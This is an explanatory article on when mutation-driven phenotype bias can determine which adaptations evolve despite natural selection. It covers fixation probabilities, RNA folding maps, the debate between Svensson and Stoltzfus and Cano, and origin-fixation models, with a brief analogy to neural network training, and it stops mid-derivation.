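# When phenotype bias overrides natural selection: population-genetic conditions and their counterparts in neural network training

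## Mutation, drift, selection and the map from genotype to phenotype

Evolution by natural selection has two stages. First, random mutations change genotypes, or genetic sequences, and some of these changes alter the phenotype, the structure or trait that a sequence produces. Selection and chance then determine which variants spread through the population. Evolutionary theory has mostly concentrated on the second stage, but the first also matters if mutation produces some phenotypes far more often than others, which biologists call phenotype bias. In the best-studied molecular examples, these frequencies differ by many orders of magnitude.

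Suppose that a population's environment changes and two new phenotypes would now do better than the present one. Phenotype A would raise reproduction by 1% and phenotype B by 10%, but random mutations of the present sequences produce A a thousand times more often than B. Selection favours B, which outcompetes A wherever the two meet, but A may take over the whole population before the first B individual is born. Either can evolve, depending on the population size, the mutation rate and the sizes of the two advantages. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar et al., 2021) notes that few biologists dispute that such a bias affects neutral changes, which make no difference to fitness. The disagreement is about adaptive changes such as A and B.

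### The Wright–Fisher model

Most of the theory uses a simple model of reproduction called the Wright-Fisher model. In the version used in *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014), a population consists of N haploid individuals, each with a single copy of a genetic sequence L letters long, that reproduce asexually. To form the next generation, the model draws N parents at random from the current one, and the same individual can be drawn more than once. An individual of the present type has weight 1 in the draw, and a variant with selection coefficient s has weight 1 + s. Each draw yields one offspring, and each letter of its sequence changes to a different letter with probability μ, the mutation rate per site. The old generation then dies. Since N is fixed, one type can become more numerous only if others become less numerous.

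If Lμ is much smaller than 1, nearly every mutant differs from its parent by a single letter, and the population produces about NLμ new mutants per generation, a number called the mutation supply.

The random draw of parents causes genetic drift, the change in the frequency of variants through chance alone. An individual of average fitness has one offspring on average, but has none with a probability of about 37%. A new mutant starts as a single individual, so drift can easily eliminate it even if it is beneficial. In a large population of constant size, its chance of vanishing in the first generation is e^(−(1+s)), according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*. For phenotype B, with its 10% advantage, that chance is 33%, only slightly lower than the 37% for a mutant with no advantage.

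A mutant that survives the early generations may eventually spread to the whole population, which is called fixation. The usual formula for its probability comes from the diffusion approximation, a method that treats the frequency of a variant as a continuous quantity. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, give it as

P(s) = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

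As s approaches zero, P approaches 1/N. This is what one would expect, since without selection each of the N individuals has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of everyone. For a modest advantage, with s small but Ns well above 1, the denominator is practically 1 and P is about 2s. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found this result early in the history of the field, and it means that a mutant with a 1% advantage disappears about 98 times out of 100. (In the Moran model, a common alternative in which individuals reproduce and die one at a time, the corresponding value is s instead of 2s.) With large advantages P flattens out and approaches 1. For a population of 1,000 the formula gives these values:

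| Selection coefficient s | Ns | Fixation probability | Relative to a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | −1 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0023 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.020 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.18 | 181 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.86 | 865 |

The first row shows that slightly harmful mutants can also reach fixation. At s = −0.001 in a population of this size, they do so about a third as often as neutral ones.

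The formula is an approximation for large populations and weak selection. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) compares it with an exact calculation for N = 1,000 and s = 0.1. The exact probability is 0.1761 and the formula gives 0.1813, which is about 3% too high. Bürger and Warren Ewens proved that the formula never underestimates the true value. For very large s, only its general shape is reliable, and above s = 1 it exceeds the probability that the mutant has any offspring at all. The true probability does flatten at large s, because it cannot exceed 1.

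This ceiling limits how strongly selection can favor one single mutant over another. However large its advantage, a beneficial mutant can fix at most N times as often as a neutral one, and at most about 50 times as often as a mutant with a 1% advantage. A single B mutant is only about nine times as likely to fix as a single A mutant, while mutation produces A a thousand times as often. Comparing these two ratios predicts that A will win, but the comparison is valid only if the fate of each mutant is settled before the next one matters. Whether this holds depends on the mutation supply.

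### How RNA sequences map to structures

A genotype-phenotype map assigns a phenotype to each genotype. The standard example is the folding of RNA, whose strands are sequences of four chemical letters, A, C, G and U. Some letters in a strand bind to one another, so the strand folds back on itself. The sequence is the genotype, and the pattern of bonds, called the secondary structure, is the phenotype. This pattern largely determines the three-dimensional shape of the molecule and hence what the molecule can do in a cell. Computer programs can quickly find the lowest-energy pattern for a sequence, so researchers can study the whole map and not just the small part that occurs in living things.

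*The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution* (Dingle, Schaper and Louis, 2015) analyses all 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, RNA sequences of 20 letters. They fold into only 11,218 different bonded structures, plus the trivial structure with no bonds, so on average about 100 million sequences share a phenotype. The sequences with a given phenotype make up its neutral set, and the fraction of all sequences in that set is the phenotype frequency.

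Neutral sets vary widely around the average, with sizes spanning about ten orders of magnitude at 20 letters. The most common 5% of bonded structures account for 58% of all sequences, and the strand without bonds accounts for another third. The other 95% of bonded structures share the small remainder.

Longer strands have too many possible sequences to fold them all, so the 2015 analysis folded random samples of sequences up to 126 letters long, estimated the neutral set size of each structure found, and fitted a curve to the results. According to the fit, the largest neutral set of a bonded structure grows with length L as 0.7 × 3.27^L, which gives about 2 × 10⁵¹ sequences at 100 letters, while the rarest structures have very few. Phenotype frequencies at 100 letters are therefore estimated to span more than fifty orders of magnitude, a figure Dingle and colleagues repeat in their 2021 paper.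 The lower end of that range is extrapolated, because random sampling almost never finds a rare structure. Theory gives the extrapolation some support. *Statistical theory of phenotype abundance distributions* (2018) derives a log-normal distribution of neutral set sizes for RNA (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) from the number of ways to arrange freely varying and constrained positions along a sequence.

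Strong bias still leaves much variety. For strands of 55 letters, the fit implies about 4 × 10¹² possible structures. One in a thousand of these, or about four billion structures, account for roughly 75% of the sequences.

Phenotype bias also occurs outside RNA, though its strength varies between systems. In *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*, Martin (2026) finds that phenotype frequencies differ by several orders of magnitude in a model of self-assembling tiles, which stands in for protein complexes, and by much less in a lattice model of protein folding. Most of this literature maps each RNA sequence only to its most stable structure, although a real RNA molecule switches among several structures and spends more time in some than in others. In Martin's RNA calculations, the bias persists when the map includes the whole ensemble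 of structures.

### What a mutation is likely to produce

Phenotype frequency describes a random draw from all possible sequences. The members of an evolving population, however, carry sequences from the neutral set of their present phenotype, and new variants arise only one or two letters away. The mutation probability φ is therefore the more direct measure. For a target phenotype, φ is the fraction of a sequence's single-letter mutations that lead to the target, averaged over all sequences in the present neutral set.

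Schaper and Louis give an example with RNA of 12 letters. The starting phenotype has a connected group of 1,932 sequences, and φ is 0.067 for one alternative structure and 0.0015 for another. Each sequence has 36 possible single-letter mutations, three at each of 12 positions. A typical sequence therefore has two or three mutations that lead to the first structure. For the second structure, the average is about 0.05 per sequence, so the great majority of sequences have none. A population whose members all carry the same sequence may have to move to a different sequence with the same phenotype before a single mutation can produce the second structure.

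Frequency and φ are only loosely related. In a map that scatters phenotypes at random over the sequences, the two are practically equal. In RNA, φ is on average close to the frequency of the target multiplied by the share of mutations that change the phenotype, but individual cases deviate widely. Schaper and Louis examined one of the most common structures for sequences of 20 letters, starting from a connected group of 460 million sequences. Single mutations lead from this group to 8,638 other phenotypes. No single mutation leads to the remaining 2,580, some of which are quite frequent in the map as a whole. Frequency therefore predicts φ well when phenotypes differ in frequency by many orders of magnitude, but poorly when they differ by a factor of ten.

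Mutational robustness is the fraction of mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. The glossary in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels at which the field uses the term. Genotype robustness concerns the mutations of one sequence, and phenotype robustness is the average over the phenotype's neutral set. Phenotype robustness is more important here. In the notation above, it is φ with the present phenotype as both source and target.

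Sequences that differ by one letter tend to fold alike, so structures are much more robust to mutation than they would be if phenotypes were scattered at random. Robustness would then equal phenotype frequency, which is extremely small for most structures. For RNA of 55 letters, Dingle and colleagues calculate that a single mutation preserves the structure about 10¹² times more often than the average phenotype frequency would suggest. Neutral sets therefore contain large networks of sequences connected by single mutations, and a population can drift along such a network without losing fitness and come within one mutation of new phenotypes. Common phenotypes also tend to be more robust than rare ones, so frequency and robustness are hard to separate in practice.

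### Mutation supply, selection strength and the frequency ratio

Much confusion about phenotype bias comes from mixing up three quantities. Mutation supply, NLμ, is the number of new mutants per generation. The product Ns measures the strength of selection against drift. The ratio of the two mutation probabilities, φ for A divided by φ for B, measures how much more often one phenotype arises than the other. The opening example shows how independent they are. Let the population have 1,000 individuals with sequences of 100 letters, and let φ be 0.01 for A and 0.00001 for B:

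| Quantity | At μ = 10⁻⁶ | At μ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation supply NLμ | 0.1 | 100 |
| Selection against drift Ns | 10 for A, 100 for B | 10 for A, 100 for B |
| Ratio of mutation probabilities | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average wait for a new A mutant | 1,000 generations | 1 generation |
| Average wait for a new B mutant | 1,000,000 generations | 1,000 generations |

A higher mutation rate raises the supply and shortens both waits, but it changes neither Ns nor the ratio. The confusion usually arises because N appears in the first two quantities. A "large population" can mean one with many mutants or one in which selection reliably overcomes drift, and these are separate conditions. *Cancer Evolution* gives the long-run frequency distribution for two variants that mutate into each other at rate u, and 2Nu and 2Ns are separate parameters in it.

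When the supply of mutations is low, each mutant is usually lost or fixed before the next one arises, so the population nearly always consists of a single genotype (the origin-fixation regime). When the supply is high, many genotypes coexist, and several beneficial mutants may spread at the same time and compete (clonal interference). Servajean and Bitbol define weak mutation as Nμ much smaller than 1, whereas Schaper and Louis use NLμ, where L is the sequence length. For sequences of 100 letters, the two criteria differ by a factor of 100.

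Neither criterion refers to a particular phenotype. An average of NLμφ new B mutants appear per generation, where φ is the value for B, and the average wait in the table is the inverse of this number. To first order, the discovery time of any phenotype is also inversely proportional to NLμφ. At the higher mutation rate, the population has a hundred new mutants in every generation but still waits a thousand generations on average for B. The fittest phenotype can therefore arise rarely even when mutations are plentiful.

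Selection is strong when Ns is well above 1 and negligible when s is well below 1/(2N), where a variant behaves almost as if neutral. Many models assume both strong selection and weak mutation, but neither implies the other. In a small population with a low mutation rate, selection may be weak, so that harmful mutations also sometimes become fixed.

### Neural network vocabulary

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs, such as images, into outputs, such as labels, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters makes the network compute one function. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the training loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch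 falls most steeply, and moves the parameters a short way in that direction. The learning rate sets the length of the step. A network is overparameterized if it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data, so that many different settings fit. In the comparison that Dingle and colleagues propose, parameter settings correspond to genotypes and functions to phenotypes. Phenotype frequency corresponds to function probability, the chance that randomly drawn parameters compute a given function. Fitness corresponds to the negative of the loss, a correspondence that *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also draws, and SGD reducing the loss corresponds to a population increasing in fitness.

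## The view that selection wins unless mutation is frequent and selection weak

Many evolutionary biologists doubt that biased mutation often determines which adaptations evolve. Their reasoning goes back to J. B. S. Haldane (1927, 1932, 1933) and R. A. Fisher (1930), two founders of mathematical population genetics. Both were responding to orthogenesis, the theory that internal tendencies of organisms steer evolution and selection plays only a minor part. They compared the speeds of mutation and selection and concluded that mutation was far too slow to move a population in a direction that selection opposes.

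### Mutation as a pressure

Their argument treats mutation as a pressure, a steady conversion of one existing variant into another. Take a large haploid population with two variants of a gene, a standard one and a second one with a disadvantage s. Let f be the share of individuals that carry the second variant, and let μ here be the chance that a standard copy mutates into it in one generation. Mutation in the other direction hardly matters while the second variant is rare. In each generation, mutation raises f by μ(1 − f) and selection lowers it by about sf(1 − f). The two changes cancel when μ = sf, so the frequency settles at

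f = μ/s.

Biologists call this mutation-selection balance. With μ = 10⁻⁶ and s = 0.01, f is 10⁻⁴, or one individual in 10,000. Even a mutation bias that raised μ a thousandfold, to 10⁻³, would bring the second variant to only 10% of the population. It would displace the standard variant completely only if μ reached s, 10,000 times the original rate.

The time scales differ just as much. Without selection, mutation at a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes about 690,000 generations to convert half the population, whereas a selective advantage of 1% carries a variant from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations.

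Biologists of the time considered selection coefficients of 0.01 or 0.001 common and knew of no mutation rates nearly so high. Fisher therefore wrote that mutation could dominate evolutionary trends only at rates "immensely greater than those which are known to occur" (quoted in Stoltzfus 2018, *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*). Arlin Stoltzfus, an evolutionary biologist and a persistent critic of this argument, notes that low mutation rates alone seemed to rule out every theory in which variation directs evolution, so nobody had to examine the history of any lineage. Julian Huxley, George Gaylord Simpson and Ernst Mayr, who helped build the mid-century consensus known as the Modern Synthesis, all repeated Fisher's conclusion.

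The argument makes one exception, for changes where s is zero, because nothing then opposes mutation and even slow mutation pressure can eventually shape a population. This is why biologists generally agree that mutation bias affects neutral changes. Many later biologists went further than this argument and took evidence of selection as evidence against a mutational explanation.

The same calculation applies to phenotypes. At the lower mutation rate in the opening example, phenotype A arises with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per individual per generation. Suppose the whole population already has phenotype B and its sequences mutate to A at this rate. A is about 8% less fit than B, so selection keeps it to about 12 individuals in a million. A cannot displace B at such a rate, no matter how much more often mutation produces A than B.

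### The conditions in the modern version

Svensson and Berger (2019), in *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution*, report "little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptive evolution". They accept that it can interact with selection when populations are small and have limited standing variation (variants already present). They consider this entirely consistent with standard theory and see no need for a new principle.

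Svensson (2022), in *Multivariate selection and the making and breaking of mutational pleiotropy*, gives a longer list of conditions. The table adds the reason why each could give biased mutation more influence:

| Condition | How it could help |
|---|---|
| Small population | Drift is stronger, so selection discriminates less reliably between variants |
| Weak selection | A disfavoured variant settles at a higher frequency μ/s |
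| High mutation rate | μ/s is higher for this reason too |
| Little standing variation | The population has to wait for new mutations |
| Limited clonal interference | A beneficial mutant can spread before a fitter one competes with it |
| Reciprocal sign epistasis | The first mutation to spread makes the other one harmful |

Epistasis means that the effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations an individual carries. In reciprocal sign epistasis, each of two mutations switches between beneficial and harmful when the other is present. Suppose that one mutation raises fitness from 1 to 1.01 and another raises it from 1 to 1.10, but an individual with both has a fitness of 0.95. A population that has fixed the first mutation can no longer gain by adding the second. It would have to lose the first, which would lower its fitness, before it could benefit from the better one. Without such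 an interaction, the population could acquire both, and the order in which they arose would have no lasting effect.

The six conditions are hard to use as a single test because Svensson does not require them all at once and they do not all apply to the same process. In some passages he joins several of them with "or", and in another he attributes them collectively to the models his opponents use. Mutation needs high mutation rates and weak selection to work as a pressure against selection. Little standing variation and limited clonal interference matter for a different process, in which selection itself spreads a common mutant before a fitter one has arisen. A high mutation rate hinders this second process because it brings the fitter mutant sooner. Svensson similarly writes that, with many mutations in every generation, the one with the highest selection coefficient will fix.

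Svensson bases his view that the effect is uncommon mainly on observations that natural populations hold abundant standing variation, that selection in nature is typically strong, and that mutation rates are low. He concludes that the conditions for the effect to play a major role are "rather restrictive, although by no means impossible", and names asexual microbes as organisms that may sometimes meet them. He writes that how often other organisms do is an empirical question.

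Svensson's chapter *The structure of evolutionary theory* also argues that a bias in mutation is more likely to become a bias in which variants reach fixation when the effective population size is smaller. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would experience the same amount of drift. The argument is sound for variants whose advantages are so small that drift can outweigh them. It does not cover a variant such as A in the opening example, which has Ns = 10 and spreads because selection favours it.

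Svensson also discusses a case in which mutation bias and selection clearly coincide. Sticklebacks that colonised freshwater lakes repeatedly lost their pelvic structures through deletions in a stretch of DNA that controls the gene *Pitx1*. The deletions recur because that stretch is fragile and breaks unusually often. Svensson grants that the high mutation rate makes the genetic change more predictable, but insists that selection in fresh water drove the evolution by spreading the deletions. His opponents agree that selection spread them, but disagree with him about whether the frequent breaks also count as a cause of the direction of evolution.

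### The assumption that the variants are already present

The pressure argument assumes that the population already contains the variants whose frequencies change. If it does, selection is extremely effective. Suppose that A and B are both present, and that A is a thousand times more common because mutation has produced it a thousand times more often. If B reproduces about 9% faster than A, the ratio of B to A grows by about 9% each generation. Unless chance eliminates B early on, A's head start from mutation only delays B's rise. The two are equally common after 81 generations, and B outnumbers A a thousand to one after another 81.

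Stoltzfus finds the same in simulations with two beneficial variants, with advantages of 1% and 2%. When both were present from the start, each at a frequency of only 0.5%, even a thousandfold mutation bias towards the weaker one had essentially no effect. He compares this to a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, where a customer who prefers cherry would choose apple only if there were no cherry pie at all.

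Whether a variant is absent depends on population size as well as μ/s. At μ/s = 10⁻⁴, a population of a million contains about 100 carriers at any time, while a population of 1,000 contains 0.1 on average and so usually has none. Phenotype bias makes the assumption even less secure for rare phenotypes. Suppose A and B each had a 1% disadvantage before the environment changed. In the population of a million, about 100 individuals would have phenotype A, but B arises a thousand times less often and would usually be missing. When selection began to favour both, mutation bias would therefore usually have left only A available.

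The assumption is most reasonable for large sexual populations and for traits that many genes affect. Suppose 100 genes influence body size, each with two equally common variants, one of which adds a unit. If each individual has one copy of each gene and the variants combine independently, individuals have 50 enlarging variants on average, with a standard deviation of 5. An individual with all 100 would be ten standard deviations above the average and would practically never occur by chance. But the population already contains all 100 enlarging variants. Sexual reproduction keeps recombining them and selection makes them more common, so over many generations the average can move far beyond the original range without any new mutations.

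According to Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023) in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, this was the standard picture of adaptation in the Modern Synthesis. In that picture, mutation supplied the population with variants, and evolution consisted of changing their frequencies and recombining them. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, concedes that the argument, which treats mutation and selection as opposing pressures, is "roughly valid" if evolution is deterministic and all the relevant variants are present at the start. He also accepts that selection can change some traits almost continuously when variants of small effect are abundant.

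Even then, mutation may influence which genes produce the result. Svensson gives the example of a trait that depends on ten genes, each with one variant that raises the trait and one that lowers it by the same amount. If selection favours an intermediate value, a population can reach it by fixing the raising variant at any five genes and the lowering variant at the other five, which gives 252 possible combinations. The order in which mutations arise can help determine which combination evolves, while selection keeps the trait the same. A possible example is the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura*, which people introduced from Europe to North America. On both continents the flies evolved longer wings at higher latitudes, but different parts of the wing lengthened. Svensson cautions that selection may have acted on existing variants in both places. He also knows of no model of mutation-biased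 adaptation for traits of this kind, although these are the traits for which his own side's assumption is strongest.

The assumption fits RNA structures much less well. An RNA strand usually cannot approach a new fold by combining many small contributions from different genes. Some sequence has to acquire the mutation that produces the fold, and if the structure is rare, the population may contain no such sequence. The same problem arises for asexual microbes descended from a single cell and for adaptations that require one particular change in one gene.

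### The step from zero copies to one

In *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, Cano, Couce and colleagues reply to Svensson's 2022 article. Their main objection is that the pressure argument does not cover the step from zero copies of a variant to one. Selection changes the variant's frequency f by about sf(1 − f), which is zero when f is zero, however large s is. Only mutation or migration can bring in the first copy.

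Equations that treat frequency as continuous leave out the step in which mutation first introduces a variant. In a population of 1,000 with μ = 10⁻⁶, they put the variant at a frequency of one in a million after the first generation, which would be a thousandth of an individual. In a real population, the frequency stays at zero for 1,000 generations on average, then jumps to one in 1,000. If the variant is beneficial and survives its early generations, selection then spreads it. Mutation can therefore influence which variant spreads by producing one sooner, or more often, than another. Its rate does not have to approach the selection coefficient s, because mutation does not have to raise the variant's frequency against selection.

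On this basis, Cano and colleagues reject several of Svensson's conditions. They argue that mutation bias doesn't require weak selection or high mutation rates to affect adaptation, because selection carries the new variant to fixation. They trace the supposed need for small populations to comments on an older model in which slightly harmful variants spread by drift. The models they defend, starting with Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's two-variant model from 2001, do not rely on such variants. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus also found effects of mutation bias well outside the regime in which mutants arise one at a time, although this does not settle how quickly the effects fade as mutations become plentiful.

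Their rejection of reciprocal sign epistasis is only partly convincing. Mutation bias can influence which beneficial mutation fixes first without such epistasis. But Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 review that a population on a fixed, finite landscape without epistasis ends at the same best genotype whatever the bias, which affects only the route and its length. On a fixed, finite landscape, then, the order in which mutations arrive can have a permanent effect only if there is some form of epistasis. The reply also fails to refute the condition that there be little standing variation, which Stoltzfus's own simulations support.

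Svensson accepts that the chance order in which mutations arise can send populations down different paths. Cano and colleagues also argue that if a random difference in arrival can matter, a predictable one must be able to matter too. This seems right in principle, but it does not show how large or common the effect is. Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2025), in *Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases*, still treat its strength and breadth as an open empirical question.

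Part of the dispute is about who deserves credit for the central formula of the two-variant model. Stoltzfus (2019) writes in *Reactionary fringe meets mutation-biased adaptation. 5. Beyond the "Synthesis" debate* that Svensson and Berger derive the formula themselves but attribute it to "classical" results by Fisher, Haldane and Motoo Kimura. He objects that none of the three made that argument. If his account is accurate, both sides accept the mathematics for new mutations but disagree about whether it was original and how often it applies.

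They also disagree about how to describe the effect. Svensson writes that mutation bias is unlikely to "overpower" selection. Cano and colleagues call this a conceptual error, because selection acts only among variants that exist: "Mutation samples from the possible, selection from the actual." When A spreads before any B individual exists, selection favours A over the old phenotype throughout, so mutation is not overpowering selection.

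## The view that the variant that arises first can win

The simplest model of a case like A and B comes from Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*. A population starts with a single type and can move to either of two beneficial variants, neither of which is present yet. One, the common variant, arises B times as often as the other. The other, the fitter variant, has a selection coefficient K times as large. (This B stands for bias, not for phenotype B of the opening example.) Yampolsky and Stoltzfus concluded that mutation bias can strongly influence which variant takes over even when mutation rates are far below selection coefficients, the situation in which Fisher and Haldane had ruled it out.

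### The odds of each outcome

Let μ₁ be the chance per generation that an individual of the old type mutates to the common variant. A population of N individuals then produces Nμ₁ new copies of this variant per generation. Each copy reaches fixation with probability π₁, so successful copies arise at the rate

R₁ = Nμ₁π₁.

In a population of 1,000 with μ₁ = 4 × 10⁻⁷ and an advantage of 1%, a new copy arises every 2,500 generations on average. About one in fifty succeeds, so the population waits roughly 127,000 generations for a successful one. Successful copies of the fitter variant arise at rate R₂ = Nμ₂π₂.

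Multiplying the two factors is valid only in the origin-fixation regime, where each new mutant arises in a population that still consists of the old type. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, derive a strict condition for this regime from neutral mutants, which take longest to spread. In a haploid population, a neutral mutant that eventually fixes needs about 2N generations, and 2N²μ other mutants arise in that time, so their rule of thumb is that 2N²μ should be well below 1. Beneficial mutants spread much faster, so the calculated rates can stay accurate even when this condition fails.

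Successful mutants of the two kinds arise independently and at random. The chance that the next one is of the common variant is therefore R₁/(R₁ + R₂), and the odds in its favour are

R₁/R₂ = (Nμ₁π₁)/(Nμ₂π₂) = (μ₁/μ₂) × (π₁/π₂).

The population size cancels from the supply terms because a larger population produces more mutants of both kinds. It still affects the fixation probabilities, but if s is modest and Ns is well above 1, π is about 2s at any population size. The ratio of fixation probabilities is then s₁/s₂, or 1/K, and the odds are about B/K.

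The fitter variant is therefore less likely to win whenever B exceeds K. Doubling a variant's mutation rate helps it exactly as much as doubling its fixation probability. Because the two variants are never present in the population at the same time, the fitter one's larger advantage only improves its chance of surviving the first few generations.

Stoltzfus and Yampolsky (2009), in *Climbing Mount Probable*, summarise the mechanism as "first come, first served". The phrase is slightly misleading, since the first mutant to arrive usually dies out. The winner is the first mutant whose lineage survives, and each new mutant is B times more likely to be the common variant than the rarer one.

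Everything needed for this calculation was available by 1927, when Haldane published the 2s result, but McCandlish and Stoltzfus found no model from before 1969 that multiplies a rate of origin by a fixation probability. Sewall Wright derived an equivalent expression for the overall rate of evolution in a different way in 1938, but they could not find anyone who had cited it for this purpose. Their history supports Stoltzfus's side in the dispute over who deserves credit for the formula, though he co-wrote that history.

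The model applies to phenotypes if μ₁ and μ₂ include all the mutations that lead to each one. B is then the ratio of the two mutation probabilities φ. For example, cells translate DNA into protein three letters at a time, and the triplet GAT stands for the amino acid aspartate. Two single-letter changes turn it into a triplet for glutamate, but only one turns it into a triplet for valine. Stoltzfus points out that even if all single-letter changes are equally frequent, with no bias in the chemistry of mutation, glutamate arises twice as often as valine, so B is 2.

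With more than two alternatives, the chance that a particular variant fixes next is its rate R divided by the sum of all the rates. A common variant may therefore be much more likely to fix next than any single competitor, but less likely than all of them combined. If its rate is 100 times that of each of 1,000 rare, fitter variants, one of the rare variants will fix first in about 91% of populations.

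### Three cases

The table gives B/K alongside more exact odds. For a large population, the exact fixation probability π solves 1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π), because a mutant's line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do.

| B | Selection coefficients (common, fitter) | K | B/K | Ratio of fixation probabilities | Exact odds for the common variant | Populations it takes over first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
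| 4 | 0.01, 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 1.97 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.005, 0.1 | 20 | 500 | 17.7 | 564 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 1, 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 3.2 | 76% |

When B is 4 and K is 2, the fitter variant still wins a third of the time, so an observer who saw only a few populations might not notice any bias.

When B is 10,000 and K is 20, the fitter variant wins in about one in 565 populations. No increase in its fitness could make it more likely to win than the common variant, because the ceiling on fixation probabilities means it can be at most 100 times as likely to fix. The opening example falls between these two cases. With B = 1,000 and K = 10, phenotype A fixes first in about 99% of populations if mutants are rare.

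In the last row, selection is so strong that fixation probabilities approach 1. The rule B/K predicts that the fitter variant will win 71% of the time, but it wins only 24%. The common variant already doubles reproduction and has a fixation probability of about 80%, so an advantage ten times as large can increase the fixation probability only a little.

Real selection coefficients can be large enough for this to matter. Cano and colleagues discuss mutations that make the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin. Their measured selection coefficients ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, which corresponds to fixation probabilities of only 0.45 to 0.83, whereas their measured mutation rates differed by a factor of 30. Under origin-fixation conditions, differences in mutation rate should therefore affect the outcome much more than differences in fitness. Very strong selection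 for resistance thus increases the relative influence of mutation bias, contrary to the idea that mutation bias matters only when selection is weak.

### Simulations at different population sizes

Stoltzfus and Yampolsky describe simulations of the 2001 model that do not assume the origin-fixation formula. Each population starts with the genotype ab. A mutation to aB, the common variant, gives an advantage of 1%, and a mutation to Ab, the fitter variant, gives an advantage of 2%. The common variant arises at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per individual per generation and the fitter one at 10⁻⁵/B. For each setting, they ran the model many times and divided the number of populations that evolved to aB by the number that evolved to Ab.

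| Population size | Ns (common, fitter) | New common mutants per generation | Odds for the common variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0001 | About B |
| 1,000 | 10, 20 | 0.01 | About B/2 |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 100 or more | 0.1 to 10 | Less than B/2, but still rising with B |

The odds favoring the common variant fall as populations grow, for two reasons. Among ten individuals, drift outweighs selection and both variants fix almost as if they were neutral, so the odds depend only on the difference in mutation rate. By 1,000 individuals, selection has its full effect on the fixation probabilities and the odds match B/K. In larger populations the odds fall below B/K because both variants are increasingly present at once and compete directly. Even in quite large populations, though, the common variant usually won if the bias was large enough.

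At N = 1,000, 2N²μ is at least 20, so the strict condition for origin-fixation fails, but B/K still predicts the results well. The model is therefore more widely useful than its derivation suggests. McCandlish and Stoltzfus call the strict regime "narrow and very difficult to justify" in nature, and want researchers to test whether it holds in each case instead of assuming it.

In a later set of simulations, Stoltzfus varied the strength of selection and the mutation rate separately. With N = 1,000 and K fixed at 2, he raised the fitter variant's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.2 and found practically no change in the odds. He argues that if mutation and selection were opposing forces, stronger selection should have reduced the effect of mutation. The result counts against that picture but doesn't show that selection is irrelevant, because he strengthened selection for both variants by the same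 factor, which kept their ratio the same. Doubling only the fitter variant's advantage would roughly halve the odds.

As the mutation rate was lowered, the odds approached B/K, which was 2, 8 and 32 for biases of 4, 16 and 64. Mutation pressure, by contrast, weakens as mutations become rarer.

Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, ran a similar simulation with biomorphs, branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins designed to illustrate the power of selection. A biomorph's genotype is nine whole numbers, and its phenotype is the resulting drawing. The starting phenotype had a fitness of 1, two alternatives had higher fitness, and every other drawing had a fitness of zero. Over a range of fitness values, the alternative that mutation produced more often fixed first even though it was less fit. The difference in supply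 came from the genotype-phenotype map, as the theory requires for phenotype bias. The simulation did not measure how long the alternative lasted after it fixed.

### Which conditions matter

The simulations support Cano and colleagues' reply to Svensson that the effect requires neither drift nor weak selection. At N = 1,000, both variants are beneficial and selection is strong relative to drift, but the common variant still wins whenever B is well above 2.

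Chance matters in a different way, because it eliminates most new mutants of both kinds. The fitter variant's factor K comes only from losing fewer mutants at this stage. If every mutant survived, the odds would rise from B/K to B. Svensson's condition that populations be small is also partly right, since drift in a very small population removes the fitter variant's advantage in fixation, which raises the odds by up to a factor of K. Small population size amplifies the effect of mutation bias but is not necessary for it.

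The effect does require adaptation from new mutations. The earlier simulations with existing variation showed that it disappears if both variants are already present in sufficient numbers. This depends on the number of copies rather than the frequency. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky used a population of 10,000, so a starting frequency of 0.5% meant 50 copies of each variant. With an advantage of 2%, at least one of 50 copies has descendants that persist about 86% of the time. In a population of 1,000, the same frequency would mean only five copies of each. Chance would then eliminate both variants in about three quarters of populations, and those populations would have to wait for new mutations.

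### What happens after the first variant wins

The odds B/K apply to the first fixation. Whether the common variant lasts depends on whether the population can later move from it to the fitter one.

Suppose that a single mutation turns the common variant into the fitter one, at the same rate μ₂ at which the old type produces it. The fitter variant now competes with a better resident, so its advantage is only about s₂ − s₁. The average wait for the replacement is about 1/(2Nμ₂(s₂ − s₁)) generations. Divided by the average wait for the first fixation, this comes to

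(B + K)/(K − 1).

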